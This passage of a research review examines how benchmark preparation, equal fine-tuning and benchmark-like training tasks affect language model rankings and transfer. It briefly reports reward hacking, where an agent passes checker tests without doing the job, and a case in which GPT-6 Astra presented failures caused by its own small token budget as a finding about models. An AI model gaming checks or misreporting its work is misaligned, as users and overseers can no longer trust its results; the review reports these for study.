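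Fine-tuning can also teach the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The practice questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension, so they can teach the format but not much of the law or medicine that MMLU covers. If newer models knew more about these subjects, they should still have scored higher after fine-tuning. The GSM8K practice set, by contrast, contains hundreds of thousands of problems that teach mathematics as well as the test format. If a newer model learned to solve word problems during pretraining and an older one learned during fine-tuning, equal scores after fine-tuning do not mean they were equally able before it.

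The conclusion about MMLU is therefore better supported than the one about GSM8K. The cloze results also support the MMLU conclusion, and they can't be a side effect of fine-tuning because they don't involve any.

Newer models led on all five of the harder benchmarks that the team tested from Hugging Face's revised leaderboard. Fine-tuning removed the lead on GPQA and MuSR, but reduced it by only 40% on BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks), 33% on the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), and 19% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The remaining leads on MATH and MMLU-Pro were statistically significant.

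The team suspects that their practice questions did not match these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the newer models' lead after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But two thirds of the lead remained, so a small real improvement is still plausible.

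Another assumption is that fine-tuning a finished model resembles mixing task data into its pretraining. To examine this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and GSM8K accuracy. It was right 74% of the time. When they replaced the older models with versions fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that training on task data is enough to reproduce the newer models' scores, but not that it caused them.

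Models trained with more compute kept their advantage after equal fine-tuning, and the advantage became clearer. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after it.

### Rankings after equal preparation

If unequal preparation distorts scores, equal preparation should make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this prediction in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, commonsense, science, medicine and mathematics. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and scored each one on that benchmark's test questions.

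They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. When the models were tested directly, the average τ was 0.52, meaning the benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. After fine-tuning, it was 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, so disagreements fell by half. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

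Showing each model five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation that involves no training, had a smaller effect, with an average τ of 0.61. This is expected if unequal preparation were causing the disagreement.

To gauge the size of the change, suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of a part common to all benchmarks and an independent part specific to that one, both normally distributed. A τ of 0.52 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.73, so 27% of the variation in scores is specific to a single benchmark. At a τ of 0.76, the correlation is 0.93 and the specific share is 7%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using principal component analysis, which computes the single scale that best summarises all the scores. That scale accounted for 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% after.

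Fine-tuning might have created the agreement, for example if some models respond better to it than others. To rule this out, the team measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, paper abstracts and forum questions from 2025, text too recent for any of the models to have trained on. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78, so the common signal was already present before fine-tuning. For chat models, the average was only 0.51, probably because training a model to follow instructions makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

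### How much of the signal is size

The common signal largely reflects scale. The measure found by principal component analysis rises with pretraining compute, and even a crude test can show that a model with 14 billion parameters is better than one with 70 million. The clearest case is Pythia, whose eight models were each trained on 300 billion tokens and differ mainly in size. Agreement among the benchmarks about these models rose from 0.25 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed much less about models of similar size.

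| Parameters (billions) | Average τ, tested directly | Average τ, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

These rows matter most for data selection, where the trial models are all the same size. Agreement rose in every group, so the benchmarks measure something in common besides size. But for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still agreed on which of two models was better only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since similar models have similar scores. The rest may be real differences in what the models are good at.

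Equal preparation also removes some differences that users care about. If one model is good at mathematics because its data was carefully selected, fine-tuning its rivals on mathematics gives them part of the same skill. The mathematics scores after fine-tuning then agree with scores on other subjects partly because a real speciality has been erased. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), Zhang therefore distinguishes direct scores, which are for people who will use a model as it is, from scores after fine-tuning, which are for people who will adapt it. The team's leaderboard, LM-Harmony, uses scores after fine-tuning.

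Zhang also recommends equal preparation to developers who are adjusting a data mixture and care about a model's long-run potential. This is sensible for a base model that will be trained further anyway. Equal preparation would discount a dataset whose only merit is teaching the format early, since later training can easily teach it. But a developer who relied on equal preparation alone might undervalue data that teaches a useful skill if the fine-tuning also teaches that skill.

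### Tests on later models

Whether models are equally prepared for a test depends on the material used to prepare them. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-question version of MATH, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. An evaluator's choice of dataset could therefore unintentionally change how models compare.

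Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question, with a reward for getting it right, and then on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It makes 32 attempts at each benchmark question and receives a reward for those that match the most common answer. To check whether training on the test questions gave the models an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

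This method raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91. It also narrowed many gaps between base models and versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematics. One such version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B had a reported score of 50.0% on MATH500, against 0.6% for the base model. After equal preparation, the fine-tuned version scored 46.3% and the base model 40.5%. The base model evidently could solve many of the problems but had not been giving answers in the expected form. The fine-tuned version's score fell, perhaps because the original team had tested it under different conditions.

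DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on the worked answers of a much stronger model, kept their lead even after all the models had been equally prepared for the test. Equal preparation can therefore preserve a real difference between models, which makes it more informative when a difference disappears.

Wang and Heckel also show that models can look worse than they are on tests they haven't been prepared for. On a benchmark of hospital records, Google's Gemma 3 1B diagnosed 21.9% of cases correctly before practice, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after. Because scores depend partly on practice with the type of task, an unfamiliar held-out task can understate a model's broad capability and a targeted one can overstate it.

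Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026 rather than fine-tuning any themselves. Most of the models had been trained further after pretraining. For each benchmark, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. If newer models get more ability out of the same compute, the ceiling should rise over time. On GPQA, BBH, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, ceilings fitted to one period up to early 2025 predicted the next period well, but on the hardest level of MATH the ceiling kept rising.

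The best models at each level of compute are probably well prepared for these tests, so a stable ceiling suggests that much of the apparent progress elsewhere came from more models being prepared for them. MATH is also one of the two benchmarks on which newer base models kept a significant lead after equal fine-tuning. The case for a real gain is therefore strongest in mathematics, although we can't tell from the ceiling whether the gain came from better pretraining data or from better training afterwards.

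## Benchmark-like tasks in the training of reasoning models and agents

Quality classifiers, mixture searches and BETR all select text for a model to imitate. Developers also train models by having them attempt problems, each paired with a program that checks the result. They do this especially with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A benchmark also pairs problems with a program that checks the results, so a developer can copy its format almost exactly without using any of its questions.

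### Practice with an automatic checker

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. One common rule, which Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use, weights each attempt by

(R − m)/s

where R is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same problem. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a pass rate of q, this happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 66% at a pass rate of 5% but less than 1% at a pass rate of 50%. Developers therefore want problems of middling difficulty. The pipeline in *SETA* (2026) makes each task harder, makes it easier or changes its setting,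 depending on how the model in training copes with it.

Choosing practice problems differs from choosing web pages because the model writes the text it learns from. A problem adds few new facts but can change how the model works, such as what it checks before it stops. The checker that grades the model's work is another proxy, because a model that passes the tests without doing the job still receives the full reward, much as a chatbot can exploit a flawed reward model.

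Much of this training openly takes its task format from benchmarks, which makes it training on the test task. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, gives an agent a real code repository and a reported issue, then runs tests on the agent's changes. According to *SETA*, three later projects extended that design into large training collections built from GitHub repositories. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) argues more generally that environments built to evaluate agents can also train them.

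### DeepSeek-R1 and the curriculum claim

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Benchmark-Driven Selection of AI*, argue that influential benchmarks have become a curriculum for reasoning models. They contributed a sequential decision-making problem to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by specialists, and used that problem to examine DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. They conclude that performance improves partly because developers use prominent benchmarks as learning material, not only because models are larger or reasoning methods are better. A benchmark used this way loses value as a test, so they consider new tasks essential for measuring whether a model can generalise.

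The mechanism is plausible, and the training collections modelled on SWE-bench show that developers borrow from benchmarks. But a single problem cannot establish that borrowing caused R1's performance. A model might do well on it because it was trained on benchmark-like problems, was trained for longer or started from a better base model. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not the full set of problems used to train it, so outsiders cannot see how closely those problems followed any benchmark. Researchers could test for causation by training two copies of one model, one on problems that resemble a benchmark and the other on problems that do not, and comparing them on tasks unlike either set.

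### Building 1,535 terminal tasks

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built practice tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. The best-known test of this skill is Terminal-Bench. Their paper, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, describes in detail how they chose the tasks.

Language models do all the work of building the tasks. One looks for kinds of professional work that existing tasks do not cover, and another researches that work in manuals, code repositories and issue reports. A third follows Terminal-Bench's format to write the instruction, the computer environment, a reference solution and a hidden checker. A separate agent then attempts the task, given only the instruction and the environment, and a review compares what it did with what the task was meant to require.

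This trial often exposes tasks that are easier than they look. In one task, the agent had to calibrate radio telescope data, but the first version included a tool that did the numerical fitting, so the agent passed by running it. The pipeline removed the fitting routines, and the next agent had to write its own and revise them when the errors stayed high. Accepted tasks can then become more complex. A later version of a hotel event scheduling task closed one hall, and moving lunch out of that hall also displaced the main session.

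The result was 1,535 tasks in 25 fields, including payroll, farming and astronomy. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task twice. Another language model reviewed the runs without being told whether they had passed and kept 2,852 of them, including failed runs with sound diagnosis. Zou and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, to imitate the runs it kept. This is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but the choice of tasks raises the same question in both.

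The planning step is based on gaps in the task collection rather than on benchmark scores, so this is a milder form of targeting than BETR's. The format still gives the model an advantage, because the teacher's runs and the team's Terminal-Bench tests both used Terminus 2, a program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the output.

### What the overlap check can detect

Zou and colleagues checked for leaked questions by comparing the 1,535 task descriptions with 3,251 items from 12 benchmark groups. No description shared a run of 13 words with any benchmark item, and overlap in five-word phrases and similarity in vocabulary were both very low. They then picked 190 pairs from the closest matches and gave the full text to a language model, which classified none of the pairs as the same problem.

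The check should catch direct copies, light rewording, and problems with only the names changed. It is weaker against thorough rewording, because the language model read only pairs that shared some wording. These were fewer than one in 25,000 of the roughly 5 million possible pairs. The team compared only descriptions, so the check would also miss a benchmark solution that the teacher model had memorised and reproduced in a run.

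The team's rules do not count shared tools, subject knowledge or ways of working as overlap. That is reasonable for a contamination check, since nobody could train a terminal agent without them. But practice on benchmark-like tasks teaches these same things, so a clean result cannot show how much of a gain is specific to the benchmark.

### Scores on unlike benchmarks

Fine-tuning raised the model's score on every benchmark the team reported. The table gives most of the results, in percent.

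| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal work | 46.8 | 60.7 | 13.9 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 5.5 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| VitaBench | Deliveries, shops and travel | 20.5 | 31.8 | 11.3 |
| τ²-bench Airline | Customer service | 79.0 | 84.5 | 5.5 |
| τ²-bench Retail | Customer service | 84.9 | 87.5 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7 | 93.3 | 6.6 |
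| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 96.9 | 98.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96.3 | 97.3 | 1.0 |
| KOR-Bench Cipher | Ciphers with unfamiliar rules | 90.1 | 91.2 | 1.1 |

AutomationBench and VitaBench provide the best evidence of transfer. Their subjects differ from terminal work, yet the gains are nearly as large as on Terminal-Bench. But like Terminal-Bench, both require the agent to take many steps and respond to the results. The mathematics tests differ more, but they provide little evidence because the original model already scored near the maximum. The gain on AIME 2025 is only two more correct answers out of 30. The customer service gains are also small enough to be partly chance.

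These results show no harm from the training elsewhere, but they do not isolate the effect of choosing benchmark-like tasks, because the comparisons are only with the original model and other terminal-task projects. Imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro on quite different tasks might have produced some of the same gains.

The content of the tasks seems to matter more than their number. Zou and colleagues reached 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with fewer than 3,000 runs. Two other projects fine-tuned the same Qwen model and tested it with the same program. One scored 49.4% with about 327,000 runs, and the other scored 52.8% with 32,000.

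They also gave both versions of the model four research problems with a 12-hour limit. In one, the agent had to combine scans of a scene taken from several viewpoints, without access to the true shape. The original model devised its own proxy score, which rewarded agreement with the first scan, and stopped after 12 minutes with a score of 0.90. The fine-tuned model reached 0.99 on a similar score, but then checked which scans its points came from and found that the score rewarded copying the first one. It changed its method, and its accuracy on the hidden scenes was 77.7, against 48.0 for the original. Each model had only one run on each of the four problems, so the results illustrate better working habits but don't measure the improvement.

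### Transfer from coding practice

The strongest reply to worries about training on benchmark-like tasks is that it can teach skills that carry over to other tasks. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI measured this by using reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. 1,000 of the tasks follow the format of SWE-bench, and 700 follow that of Terminal-Bench.

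The reward was the share of requested checks that the model's work passed, but it was zero if the work broke anything that had functioned before. Work that passed 3 of 12 checks received 0.25, and work that passed all 12 but broke one existing feature received zero.

| Benchmark | Newer than the training tasks | Before | After | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 | 12% |
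| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 | 45% |
| DeepSWE | Yes | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Yes | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Yes | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8% |
| SWE-Marathon | Yes | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 21% |

Four of the six benchmarks came out after Surge had collected the tasks, so their questions could not have influenced which tasks were chosen. The combined gain on the newer benchmarks is statistically significant (p = 0.004), counting the two related versions of Terminal-Bench as one. The tasks in SWE-Marathon require building complete software systems, which can take an agent hours, and no training task was that long. It has only 20 tasks, though, and the model went from solving one to solving five.

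Mehta and colleagues think the model learned how to finish work. On DeepSWE, half of the original model's failed attempts had passed at least 86% of the target tests. They compared attempts from before and after training and found that the original model had overlooked requirements, tested too narrowly, broken existing features or relied on unchecked assumptions, while the trained model had avoided these mistakes. However, they made these comparisons only for tasks that the trained model newly solved, so the improvement may be less consistent than it looks.

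All six benchmarks involve programming or terminal work with automatic checks, so the experiment measures transfer between similar tasks. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks are valuable. The team says it did not select the tasks to raise benchmark scores, but it used the two formats most common in tests of coding agents.

Two other projects found similar transfer from generated terminal tasks. *Tmax* (2026) reports that training on 13,565 of these tasks also improved results on SWE-Bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and on AIME's mathematics problems. The gains in *Endless Terminals* (2026) were much smaller. Its tasks predate Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its best model improved from solving about one of that benchmark's 89 tasks to about six.

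These gains may not come from the tasks' resemblance to the benchmark. Mehta and colleagues report that their group had earlier trained a model on office tasks with no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. That gain is slightly larger than the one from the 1,700 coding tasks, although the starting scores were very different. If long, carefully checked tasks of any kind help, developers have less reason to copy a benchmark's format.

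Gains transfer less well to tasks without checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics performance nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with a checker. But when the reward came from a checker, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off regardless of the prompts. The study did not test long agent tasks.

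### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group, has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on work done by its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Models receive tasks such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The October round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

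A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were almost tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On the graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

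This shows a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness for one organisation's work, but not that the choice of training data caused it. Hong and colleagues mention training to the benchmark as one reason why scores differ from performance on real work, but also point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In October, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set too small a token budget for a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

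A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. But those two models tied at 65% on Epoch's graded work in October, so the 17-point gap is specific to their successors.

The models ranked differently on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's result may therefore depend partly on the kind of work Epoch does.

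OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how they chose the training tasks for these models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one company followed benchmarks more closely than the other, or whether that would account for any of the 17 points.
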